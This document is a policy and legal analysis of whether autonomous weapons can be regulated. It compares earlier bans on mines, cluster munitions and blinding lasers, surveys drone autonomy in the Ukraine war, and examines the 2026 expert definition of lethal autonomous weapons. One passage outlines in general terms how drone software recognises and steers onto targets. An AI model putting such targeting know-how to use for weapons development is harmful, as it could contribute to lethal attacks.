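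Mines allow a direct comparison because states have regulated them through both a protocol and a ban. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States all accepted the amended CCW protocol but stayed out of the Ottawa Convention, so only the protocol binds the states with the strongest interest in mines. But the protocol seems to have had less effect than the ban. All of these states except the United States are on Landmine Monitor's list of twelve countries that make, develop or acquire anti-personnel mines, or have not ruled out doing so. India and Pakistan mined much of their border during the crisis of 2001–2002, and Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since February 2022.

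*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a Yale Law Journal article, draws the opposite lesson from the 1996 protocol, arguing that regulation would probably do more than an outright ban to make autonomous weapons comply with international law. The protocol's membership supports that argument, but its results are harder to assess because much of what its members' armies do with mines is lawful under it, and nobody inspects the rest.

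### What the casualty figures can show

Landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The 2024 total was 6,279. The annual count had fallen from roughly 9,000 recorded in 1999 to a low of under 4,000 in the early 2010s.

These totals measure the ban's success only loosely. They include casualties from shells and bombs that the Ottawa Convention does not cover, and old mines keep killing people long after an army stops laying them. In 2024, improvised mines, many of them the work of armed groups, caused the most casualties, at 2,077. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020.

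The location of the victims is more informative. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported 1,891 casualties in Myanmar in 2025 and 1,602 in Syria, together half the world total. Neither country ever joined the mine ban convention. The new report found recent mine use by four non-members, Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by one member, Ukraine. It seems clear that the convention has failed to reach many of the people in danger, but that doesn't mean it has failed to change its members.

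### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters many small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and then act much like mines. Norway and like-minded countries began negotiations on a ban outside the CCW in late 2006. States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008, and it entered into force in August 2010 (Cluster Munition Coalition, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025). The convention bans use, production, transfer and stockpiling. A parallel attempt to agree on a weaker CCW protocol failed in 2011.

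Members have kept to the ban on cluster munitions unusually well. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) counts 112 members. The 42 that had declared stocks have destroyed them all, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million small bombs. No member is confirmed to have used, made or transferred cluster munitions since it joined. Somebody used them in the north of Mali, a member state, in May 2026, but investigators have not established who.

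Countries outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions are still using and producing the weapons, and casualties have risen. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026), Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240% more than in 2024, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG (2026). Ukraine had 927 of those casualties. Eighteen countries still make the weapons or reserve the right to, and nine showed signs of new production. Israel, whose last known manufacturer had stopped by 2020, agreed in September 2025 to produce them for the United States over three years.

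The convention's influence on non-members may be weakening as well. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) records that 138 states, including 25 non-members, voted for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention in December 2025. The United States voted against it for the first time since the resolution began in 2015, and Russia was the only other state to vote against. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine with the help of private companies. One of the companies is from Bulgaria, which is a member, so the plan could test the convention's ban on assisting with transfers.

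### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention too. Liang's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that they cited growing threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus. Finland soon followed. The five notified the UN that summer, and after the required six months Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* (2026), and Poland left in February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

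Three of the withdrawing states, Finland, Lithuania and Poland, plan to produce mines. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Finland and Lithuania wanted to supply Ukraine as well as themselves.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the convention. The other members replied in December that the convention does not allow this. In their final report, they expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered this wording too weak.

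The Ottawa Convention has lost only a small share of its members. Five left and Lebanon joined, taking the total from 166 to 162. But the five were among the members that had come to give up the most by keeping the ban, and a member that expects no invasion gives up little by staying. Norway is the best evidence that a threatened member may still keep the ban. It also borders Russia but decided to stay, and public commitment to the ban probably influenced its decision.

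The exits also show that a ban and a protocol can work together. All five states that left the ban are still bound by the amended CCW protocol, including its weaker conditions on anti-personnel mines. This is a reason to keep rules in a CCW protocol even if some states later agree a ban, although it assumes that a state leaving one treaty under pressure will not leave the other.

A protocol that leaves a weapon usable may last longer simply because members have less reason to quit it. No state has withdrawn from the amended mines protocol, but Russia can be a member and still lay mines on a very large scale. Durability alone is therefore a poor test of a rule.

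### Do states ban only what they can spare?

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the law professor Sean Watts (2015) offers a general explanation for this mixed record. He divides weapons into those that have tolerated legal regulation and those that have resisted it, and identifies six criteria that help tell them apart: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. On this view, a rule's success depends heavily on the weapon it covers, and diplomats should spend their limited time on weapons that are likely to tolerate regulation.

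A weapon's military effectiveness explains much of whether states accept and keep limits on it. In 1936 the main naval powers confirmed that a submarine must bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Doing so exposed the submarine to attack, and both Germany and the United States abandoned the rule in the Second World War. Blinding lasers were easier to ban because they were new, had no record in battle, were in service only in small numbers and caused an injury that medicine could not repair.

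This account has a weakness, because states have regulated only a small number of weapons, and six criteria without fixed weights can explain almost any outcome after the event. Anti-personnel mines were old, cheap and present in most of the world's arsenals, which should have made them resistant to regulation. Their notoriety and many armies' doubts about their value may explain why they were banned anyway, but it would have been hard to predict the Ottawa Convention from those factors in 1990.

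The criteria also raise a problem with using these cases to choose between protocols and bans. If states ban the weapons they are ready to give up, a ban will look successful even if it changes nothing. Similarly, governments that don't expect to need a weapon join the treaty and those that do stay out, so members would have a record of no use even if the treaty restrained nobody. Withdrawals add to this effect by removing members whose needs have changed.

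In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, retired US Army lawyer Brian Cox makes the related argument that a process outside the CCW might produce a treaty with many members but no consensus among the states that invest in autonomous weapons. Cox wants the United States to resist such a process, and his argument supports that policy, but it is mostly right as a description of who joined the two existing bans.

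Selection can't explain everything, however. Britain used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, signed the ban five years later and destroyed its stock. Members destroyed 1.49 million munitions in all, and some of these states had recently used such weapons in war. The negotiations and the campaign around them are the most likely reasons these governments changed their minds. American restraint on mines also suggests this kind of influence, because the United States had no treaty obligation to stop producing them.

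A weapons ban is tested hardest when a member is at war. Ukraine was bound by the mine ban when Russia invaded in 2022, and the evidence that it has used anti-personnel mines has grown since. It has also used cluster munitions, though it had never joined the convention banning them. One case proves little, but it suggests that the good record of both bans is partly due to how rarely their members have had to fight for survival.

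### How autonomy scores

*Autonomous weapons* (Watts, 2016) applied the same model to autonomous weapon systems. These weapons showed signs of both tolerance of regulation and resistance to it, but resistance prevailed, mainly because nobody knew how effective they would be. Watts therefore thought states were unlikely to agree soon to a specific rule or a preemptive ban with meaningful participation, and ten years later they still have not.

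The table compares autonomous weapons with blinding lasers as they stood in 1995. It uses Watts's six criteria and adds a seventh, substitutes, meaning other ways for an army to do the same job. The scores are rough judgements.

| Factor | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons in 2026 | Autonomy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Unproven in battle | Proven against missiles, less certain in attack | Resistant |
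| Novelty | New | Old in mines and ship defences, new in AI targeting | Mixed |
| Deployment | Almost none | Defensive systems in service for decades | Resistant |
| Medical compatibility | Damage that doctors cannot repair | The same wounds as other weapons | Resistant |
| Disruptiveness | Low | Possibly high | Mixed |
| Notoriety | Widespread fear of blindness | Public unease, but no well-known victims | Mixed |
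| Substitutes | Many | Remote control, where the radio link and human reactions are good enough | Mixed |

Uncertainty about effectiveness seems to have led states to give up blinding lasers, which were untested, but to hold on to autonomous weapons. This may be because armies could already see that blinding would add little to the weapons they had, whereas they suspect that autonomy could add a great deal and do not want to renounce it before they know. The war in Ukraine has strengthened this suspicion, because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish the attack alone does not need the link.

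Jamming also weakens the most obvious substitute for autonomy, a human operator. An army that gives up victim-triggered mines can use mines that a soldier detonates, but an army that gives up autonomy can't rely on a human operator where the enemy blocks the signal or a missile arrives faster than a person can react. States handled a similar problem in the cluster munitions ban by exempting munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each one is heavy enough, can destroy and deactivate itself, and is designed to detect and engage a single target. They banned the indiscriminate version and kept a more selective one that partly relies on sensors to find its target.

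Disruptiveness could make states either more or less willing to accept limits. A military power that fears cheap swarms in the hands of weaker enemies has a reason to want limits, while one that expects to lead in the technology has a reason to refuse them. The effect of notoriety is easier to judge. Campaigners have made "killer robots" a familiar phrase, but campaigners against mines and blinding lasers could point to amputees and to blindness, which everybody can imagine. A person killed by an autonomous weapon looks like any other casualty of war, and investigators may not be able to tell that no human chose the target.

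The scores improve if the question is limited to autonomous weapons that select and attack people. These are less common than missile defences, armies have more substitutes for them, and the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill causes most of the public unease. On these three measures, they resemble blinding lasers more than autonomous weapons as a whole do, although the resemblance weakens as more armies field them.

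## Why is autonomy not a weapon type like mines or lasers?

Mines and blinding lasers are objects that an inspector can pick up and take apart, whereas autonomy depends on which steps in an attack the software performs. Two drones with the same airframe, camera and warhead can therefore differ completely in how autonomous they are. An army can add autonomy to a drone it already owns, turn it off again, or run it on a computer far from the front. This makes autonomy hard to regulate with any method that covers one weapon at a time, although some of the difficulties are older than the debate about autonomy suggests.

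### The steps of an attack

*Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) divides an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, selecting and engaging a target, then assessing the effects. Finding means noticing a possible target, fixing means establishing exactly where it is, and tracking means following it if it moves. Selecting means deciding to attack that object rather than another, and engaging means using force against it.

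Software can take over each step separately. A drone that flies between waypoints by satellite navigation already automates part of finding a target, and few people object to that. The debate is about the critical functions (identifying, selecting and engaging a target), because handing those to software removes a person from the decision to use force.

Many newer attack drones use software that identifies targets in camera images. Developers train a recognition model on labelled pictures. In flight, the model draws a box around each object it recognizes and assigns a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Another program checks whether the label is on a list of permitted targets and the score meets a set minimum. If so, a steering program keeps the box in the centre of the picture until the drone hits the object. The list and the minimum score serve as what the ICRC calls a target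 profile, and a programmer can change either without changing the drone's hardware.

### One drone in four configurations

Imagine a small fixed-wing drone with a camera in its nose, an onboard computer and a warhead that explodes on impact. An army could use it in four ways.

In the piloted configuration, a pilot watches the video, finds a truck, judges that it is military and steers the drone into it. If the enemy jams the radio link 500 metres from the truck, the drone will probably miss.

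In the assisted configuration, the pilot finds the truck and marks it on the screen, and the software steers the last few hundred metres. Jamming no longer matters once the software has locked on. The software may switch from the marked truck to a similar one beside it, but a person decided what to attack.

In the vehicle-seeking configuration, an operator draws a search area on a map, enters "military truck" as the target class and launches the drone. The software scans the area, recognizes a truck, picks one if there are several, and attacks. At launch, nobody knows which truck the drone will hit or who will be in it.

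The person-seeking configuration works the same way, except that the target class is people.

| Step | Piloted | Assisted | Vehicle-seeking | Person-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Finding and identifying a target | Person | Person | Software | Software |
| Selecting which target to attack | Person | Person | Software | Software |
| Steering the final approach | Person | Software | Software | Software |
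| Autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The airframe and the warhead are the same in every column. An assisted drone already carries the camera and computer that a vehicle-seeking drone needs, so converting one into the other may require only new software. Going from targeting vehicles to targeting people can be an even smaller technical change, because common recognition models can already label both. The legal change is much bigger, because a camera image is often not enough to determine whether a person is a lawful target.

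The line between assisted and vehicle-seeking drones is also less sharp than it appears in the table. If the software draws a box around a truck before the pilot has noticed it, and the pilot has two seconds to press a button, the pilot formally selects the target but adds very little to the decision. If the software starts its own search only when the radio link fails, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon mid-flight when the enemy switches on a jammer. How the definition that experts agreed in September 2026 classifies such cases is a separate question.

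### Which configurations have appeared in Ukraine

Pilots still flew most of the drones in the war in June 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). The two armies were launching thousands of drones a day.

The assisted configuration has spread quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, which took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 on short-range quadcopters and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

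The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, that such guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones could then do what had taken eight or nine. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. A person still picks the target. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls this "task-level autonomy".

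Evidence that software has selected targets by itself is thinner and more recent. In March 2025, the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar still said that nobody had deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine, according to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. A year later, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), she concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. The drones had also picked targets in jammed areas and used visual markings to fly in coordinated groups.

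The best-documented attack was in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that, as it approached, its software looked for a type of target its developers had trained it to recognize, such as propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

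Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The evidence comes mainly from one side in the war, Ukrainian officials and experts, but the American reporters saw and photographed the computers inside two similar drones.

This attack was closest to the vehicle-seeking configuration, with fuel tanks in place of vehicles and a search area about the size of a petrol station. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That is true only of the last step, because a person chose the petrol station. The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been poor steering, not a mistaken choice of target. Whether the software "selected a target" depends on whether the target was the station or the tank. A treaty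 would need to settle this, because lawyers for the attacking state would certainly offer their own interpretation.

Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea of systems that select targets independently, according to Meduza. No deaths had been reported by August 2026. None of these accounts describes a drone that searched for people as a class of target.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (Bondar and Mande, 2026) states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that receives only a goal and then works out the route, the search and the method of attack. This seems to contradict the finding about the V2U, but the ICRC's definition is much broader and already covers a drone that flies to a place a person chose and picks an object there. By that definition, autonomous attack drones have very probably arrived, in small numbers. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal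 race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years.

### Why a rule about the drone is not enough

Suppose a treaty bans person-seeking drones and restricts vehicle-seeking ones. If an inspector examines the imaginary drone on the day the army receives it, the findings may be out of date a week later. To change what sets off 10,000 mines, workers have to open or replace 10,000 fuses, but an army can change what 10,000 drones target by sending them all the same update. Bondar describes how Russian engineers already turn a proven airframe from a loitering munition into a reconnaissance or supply drone with small physical changes and new software. Guidance software also moves easily from one type of weapon to another, according to the Ukrainian outlet AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Russia's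 autonomous long-range weapons).

An army can also reverse the change, using the same drone in the assisted configuration one day and as a vehicle-seeker the next. This makes it hard to count the autonomous weapons an army owns. Sauer contrasts this with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which relied on defining and counting pieces of hardware. An accurate count of autonomous drones may have to include every drone with a camera and a good enough computer.

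The inspector also can't see from outside whether a weapon chooses its own targets. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to infer it from clues. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, sent no radio signals, and each carried a small computer, but none of this is conclusive. A drone without an antenna might fly to fixed coordinates, as many missiles do, and a drone with an antenna might still choose its own target once the link fails. The most direct evidence was the program code, which listed the kinds of object the drone would attack. Investigators could read it because nobody had encrypted it, a mistake that is easy to correct. This makes breaches harder to prove, though whether an inspection system could overcome the problem is a question about verification.

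The targeting software need not be in the drone. For example, a reconnaissance aircraft could film a road, and a server hundreds of kilometres away could recognize a truck in the footage and send its position to the nearest attack drone, which would fly there and explode. An inspector who took the drone apart would find an autopilot but no targeting software, even though the system as a whole seeks out vehicles. The lawyer Maya Brehm, whom Sauer quotes, concluded in 2017 that it is "far from clear" where and when such a weapon begins and ends.

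Armies are already building networks of this kind. Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, and helps coordinate around 400 types of drone. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that Ukraine wants a single system to recommend decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. People still make the combat decisions, so the network is a decision-support system. But Tsvok expects that AI may eventually outpace the people who approve its recommendations. If commanders then dropped the approval step, the network would become an autonomous weapon system without any change to the drones.

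Bondar and Mande want American rules to reflect this. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days. Their proposal, published by CSIS, is that the directive should cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that commands one. They want to help the United States field such systems faster, so they have no obvious interest in exaggerating a problem for arms control. Their definition follows the logic of the existing one. In a treaty, though, it would extend the scope from weapons to military computing, where governments guard their secrets closely.

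Drawing the line at the parts works no better. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module for civilian robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia, but resellers offer it and the company can't track each one. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found another in a new Russian cruise missile, with a manufacturing date of March 2025, when Western export restrictions were already in force. Bondar identified 705 components relevant to AI in Russian unmanned systems. Most were commercial electronics, and more than half came from US-based companies.

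Even the tools for writing the software are general-purpose. According to *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026), the AI company Anthropic has reported that Russian operators hand whole weapons-development workflows to AI agents. A state could hardly give up such parts and tools without giving up much of its civilian technology.

States have relied on some autonomous weapons for decades. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source without any human supervision. The Phalanx gun on warships and the Patriot air-defence system can fire without human input. These weapons are technically similar to a vehicle-seeking drone. If programmers changed that drone's target class to incoming drones, and engineers made it fast enough, it would be an air-defence weapon that few governments would want to give up.

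Sauer recounts that early in the CCW talks, some states tried to solve this problem by labelling such defences "automatic", to keep them out of the debate about "autonomous" weapons. The label was politically convenient, but it doesn't identify a difference in who or what selects the target. A treaty could instead exempt weapons by target and place of use, but it would then be regulating circumstances, and the category of weapon would matter very little.

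### Rosert and Sauer's comparison

In 2020, Sauer and the political scientist Elvira Rosert argued more broadly that campaigners against autonomous weapons were copying a strategy that had worked for weapons of a different kind. They compared the campaign with earlier ones against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

Mines and lasers come in many designs, but they are fairly easy to recognize and categorize. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any platform, and its degree may vary between tasks and from one moment to the next. This makes it harder to draft rules and also to campaign for them, because stigmatizing a weapon requires a clear line between that weapon and others. Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury that campaigners could use as evidence and as a symbol.

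Rosert and Sauer's last point is that an autonomous weapon does not necessarily break the rules that campaigners invoked against mines and blinding lasers. Campaigners argued that mines were indiscriminate and that blinding lasers caused unnecessary suffering, and IHL already prohibited weapons of both kinds. A Harpy that destroys a military radar in an empty desert is probably lawful. If campaigners base their case on machines' inability to tell soldiers from civilians, better software could undermine it.

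They therefore recommended that states write down a duty to keep human control over the use of force, rather than keep trying to outlaw a category of weapon. Sauer later went further and called the attempt to define lethal autonomous weapons misconceived from the start. On this account, states need to agree on what a person must do in every attack, but they don't first need to agree on which machines belong on a list.

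The argument is convincing about recognition, stigma and the weakness of arguments based on indiscriminate effects, but less convincing about earlier treaties. Rosert and Sauer described sorting weapons into categories as essential to all previous regulation, but only one of the five CCW protocols concerns a single technology. The two cases they chose, lasers and anti-personnel mines, are among those that fit this approach best.

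### How far mines are a precedent

Mines are also the best evidence that autonomy in weapons is not new. They meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and states have put conditions on them since 1907. Sensor-based targeting is even one of the conditions for exempting a weapon from the cluster munitions ban.

Protocol II has an even closer parallel to the four-configuration drone, because it can put the same artillery shell in three legal categories depending on what sets it off. A rule can therefore distinguish between weapons that are identical except for their triggers, and nobody seems to have found this incoherent for shells.

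Several of the other difficulties also have precedents. The Ottawa Convention bans improvised mines even though armed groups make them from civilian materials. Most armies already owned anti-personnel mines when negotiators set out to prohibit them, which made a ban harder to achieve but not impossible. An inspector of drone software would depend on design documents, much as an inspector of blinding lasers would.

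The comparison with mines is weaker in other respects. An army can record and fence the place where it lays a mine, but a drone searches for its target, so the user has to foresee what might be present across the whole search area. A mine's pressure plate is crude but easy to understand, since anything heavy enough will set it off. A recognition model learns its categories from examples, and it may respond to a tractor or a shadow in ways that even its developers did not expect. Rules on where and when a drone is used can partly deal with the first problem, and testing can partly deal with the second, though neither is as simple as it is for a mine.

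Remote updates and networks appear less often in the older treaties. A buried pressure mine keeps the fuse it was laid with, and the fuse is inside the mine. Protocol II's rules could therefore apply to the munition itself, on the assumption that they would keep covering the fuse. The equivalent rule for the hypothetical drone would have to cover the targeting function after every update and on whatever computer ran it.

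## Can a protocol define a function instead of a weapon?

Yes, and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has already agreed on such a definition. Paragraph 25 of the report it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) by what it can do to a target without human intervention, and mentions no type of weapon, sensor or ammunition. The definition fits the central case well, a weapon that soldiers send into an area to find its own targets. It is far less clear whether it covers networks of sensors and some missiles that armies have used for decades. It mostly does not cover software that only recommends targets, or police use outside armed conflict.

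### Six versions in two years

The group spent most of its first meeting, in November 2017, on definitions. According to *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, a policy brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies, Britain treated autonomy as a quality of the whole system. Its defence ministry counted a machine as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No such machine existed, so this approach would have put off regulation indefinitely. Switzerland and the ICRC looked instead at which tasks a weapon performs by itself. Their approach prevailed, and in 2019 the group agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was among the essential characteristics of these weapons.

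From 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised between meetings. The table traces the critical functions from that text to the adopted paragraph. It relies mainly on the drafting history in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a working paper by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter.

| Version | What the system does | Main consequence |
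|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2024 | "identify, select and engage a target", or support these tasks | Could have reached software that only assists |
| 8 November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | A weapon could qualify without identifying targets itself |
| 12 May 2025 | "select and engage" | Identification counts as part of selection |
| 18 December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | A weapon must do all three |
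| 5 June 2026 | The same three functions | An exclusion applies where people choose the specific target |
| 4 September 2026 | The same three, "in a way that results in loss of life" | The capacity to kill becomes part of the main sentence |

Whether the definition uses "and" or "and/or" changes which weapons it covers. If an analyst identifies twelve tanks on a satellite image, and a drone picks one of them and attacks it, the drone is a LAWS under "and/or". Under "and", it probably isn't, because a person identified the tanks. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the "and/or" version as having provisional consensus in the group, but that version lasted only six months. Norway later described the move to a cumulative list, joined by "and", as a big concession.

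States also disagreed about what "identify" means. In den Bosch dropped the word in May 2025, reasoning that a system has to identify a target before it can select one. Some delegations objected that these are separate phases of targeting, and the word came back. Sari counts at least five senses in the group's records:

- detecting that something is there;
- confirming that it is the particular target the operator assigned;
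- matching it against a stored target profile;
- building that profile before the mission;
- judging that the target is a lawful military objective.

In September 2025 the group discussed a definition based on matching but left it out of the December text, so paragraph 25 depends on a term with no agreed meaning. Matching would be the best choice for a treaty because engineers can test whether a system does it. The legal sense would be the worst, since few machines assess lawfulness and the definition would therefore cover hardly any weapons.

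South Africa proposed a related change in the final week, adding "positively" before "identify" to require more certainty. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the 31 August session, records Norway's reply that the definition would then exclude weapons too crude to identify anything reliably, the kind that should worry states most. Norway was right to resist the change, because a definition has to cover unreliable weapons as well as reliable ones.

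The report's wording was not settled until shortly before its adoption. UNODA (2026) lists a set of suggestions on paragraph 25 alone, dated 31 August, and a new draft of the whole report dated 3 September, one day before adoption. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

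### What counts as one system

Paragraph 25 begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts used stricter language. The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination", and the June version applied "functionally integrated" to the components.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari explains that the older phrase limited the system to parts the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station did not count as part of the system.

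Several states disliked the phrase. Israel feared that it would draw in outside equipment and wanted the definition to cover only a weapon's "integral" components. The United States wanted to make clear that the system as a whole performs the functions, whatever each part does. Russia wanted to ensure that the definition covered systems whose weapons and control elements are in separate units. In den Bosch settled on "operating together" and told the group that it "ultimately conveys the same meaning" while avoiding words that delegations understood differently.

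Sari doubts this. Engineers normally design a launcher and a missile for each other, but equipment can also work together much more loosely. In a military network, the machines that spot a target, confirm it and attack it may change from one strike to the next, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon system.

In den Bosch probably described the delegates' intentions correctly, but Sari has the better reading of the words. The looser phrase also allows a drone and the distant server that guides it to count as one weapon. A definition limited to integral parts would have made it easy to avoid regulation by moving the targeting software elsewhere. The looser phrase leaves it unclear how far a weapon extends, but a treaty could reduce that uncertainty by covering only components that contribute directly to a particular attack.

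### Capability instead of purpose

The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". Israel and India preferred "designed to" over "capable of", and China wanted the definition to cover systems designed to kill people. Israel pointed out that CCW protocols already define weapons by design. In den Bosch replied that the protocol with that wording was not his favourite. India took him to mean Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, and answered that "primarily designed" had caused the trouble there, not "designed" alone.

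Switzerland replied that a test based on design would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. Norway added that design intent is hard to prove, since engineers build most weapons to produce a physical effect that soldiers can use in several ways. The history of smoke shells and white phosphorus supports both objections.

A test of capability also deals with weapons that have more than one mode. A gun with an automatic setting is capable of engaging targets on its own, even if its crew has so far approved every shot. An army can't exclude the gun from the definition by promising not to use that setting.

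Sari's second criticism is that "capable" is too broad. He argues that, read literally, the definition could cover single sensors or computers because they are capable of contributing to an attack. Governments might then have to review them under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that requires its members to check whether new weapons would be lawful. The first part of this argument seems overstated, because grammatically the combination has to be capable of all three functions, and a radar alone isn't. But his point about legal reviews still holds, because a state that reviews the whole combination will have to examine the radar too.

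Software updates also complicate the definition. If "capable" includes anything an update could add, almost every drone with a camera and a good computer is a LAWS. If it covers only the software now installed, an update can move a drone into or out of the category. The narrower reading is more sensible, but inspectors would then need to know which software the drone was running at the time of an attack.

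### Whose death, and when?

Delegations had argued for years about the word "lethal". The December 2025 text addressed it in a separate clause, under which a system still counted as a LAWS even if someone used it only to injure people or destroy objects. Russia, the United States, India and Israel wanted lethality in the main sentence. France and Austria answered that IHL contains no such category.

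Norway objected that if a weapon has to cause a death to qualify, nobody can classify it until it has been fired. The word "capable" largely solves this problem, which the adopted phrase "in a way that results in loss of life" seems to create. A drone that can kill the crew of a truck meets the test even if the first truck it destroys is empty. On a stricter reading, which Russia's statement in August would support, attacks that kill nobody fall outside the group's subject. Only the reading based on what a weapon can do works for legal reviews, because they have to take place before the weapon is used.

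The phrase also doesn't specify whose life counts. The three people killed in Zaporizhzhia were apparently not the drone's target, but its attack still resulted in loss of life, so the natural reading covers it. The phrase probably doesn't cover an interceptor that can only ram unmanned drones, unless deaths from falling debris count.

### The person who intervenes

The last condition is that the system acts "without intervention by a human being operating the system". People are always involved somewhere, whether in building the weapon, choosing the area, loading the target profile or launching it. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated even in a truly autonomous weapon, and that a definition should therefore focus on how the operator and the machine divide the work.

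The drafts tried to do this in two sentences. Under the first sentence of the June 2026 version, a weapon could still be a LAWS if a person had determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second excluded a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined "the specific target or group of targets". A weapon could therefore still be a LAWS if its operator entered "military truck", which is a characteristic, but not if the operator marked one truck on a screen, which is a specific target.

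The word "group" is the problem. Pakistan pointed out that armies generally determine groups of targets by their characteristics, so the second sentence could cancel the first. If a commander sends a drone after "the tanks in this valley", and those tanks count as a group that the commander has determined, the drone isn't autonomous, even though it alone decides which tank to hit and when. In den Bosch proposed "specific group of targets". The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", so that the commander would have to pick out each tank. Switzerland agreed, because a "specific group" might mean every tank in a populated area over a long period.

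Brazil raised a problem that neither wording solves. People might assign a loitering munition one particular target, but it might then search for hours or days while its surroundings change completely. Brazil wanted to exclude a weapon only if people had also chosen "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Türkiye, by contrast, would accept drafting changes only if they kept the whole exclusion.

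The ICRC's word order is better. An exclusion for targets that people have really chosen is reasonable, but unless it requires people to choose each target individually, it could exempt most of the weapons that led to the talks. States negotiating any treaty with such an exclusion will have to decide whether to include that requirement.

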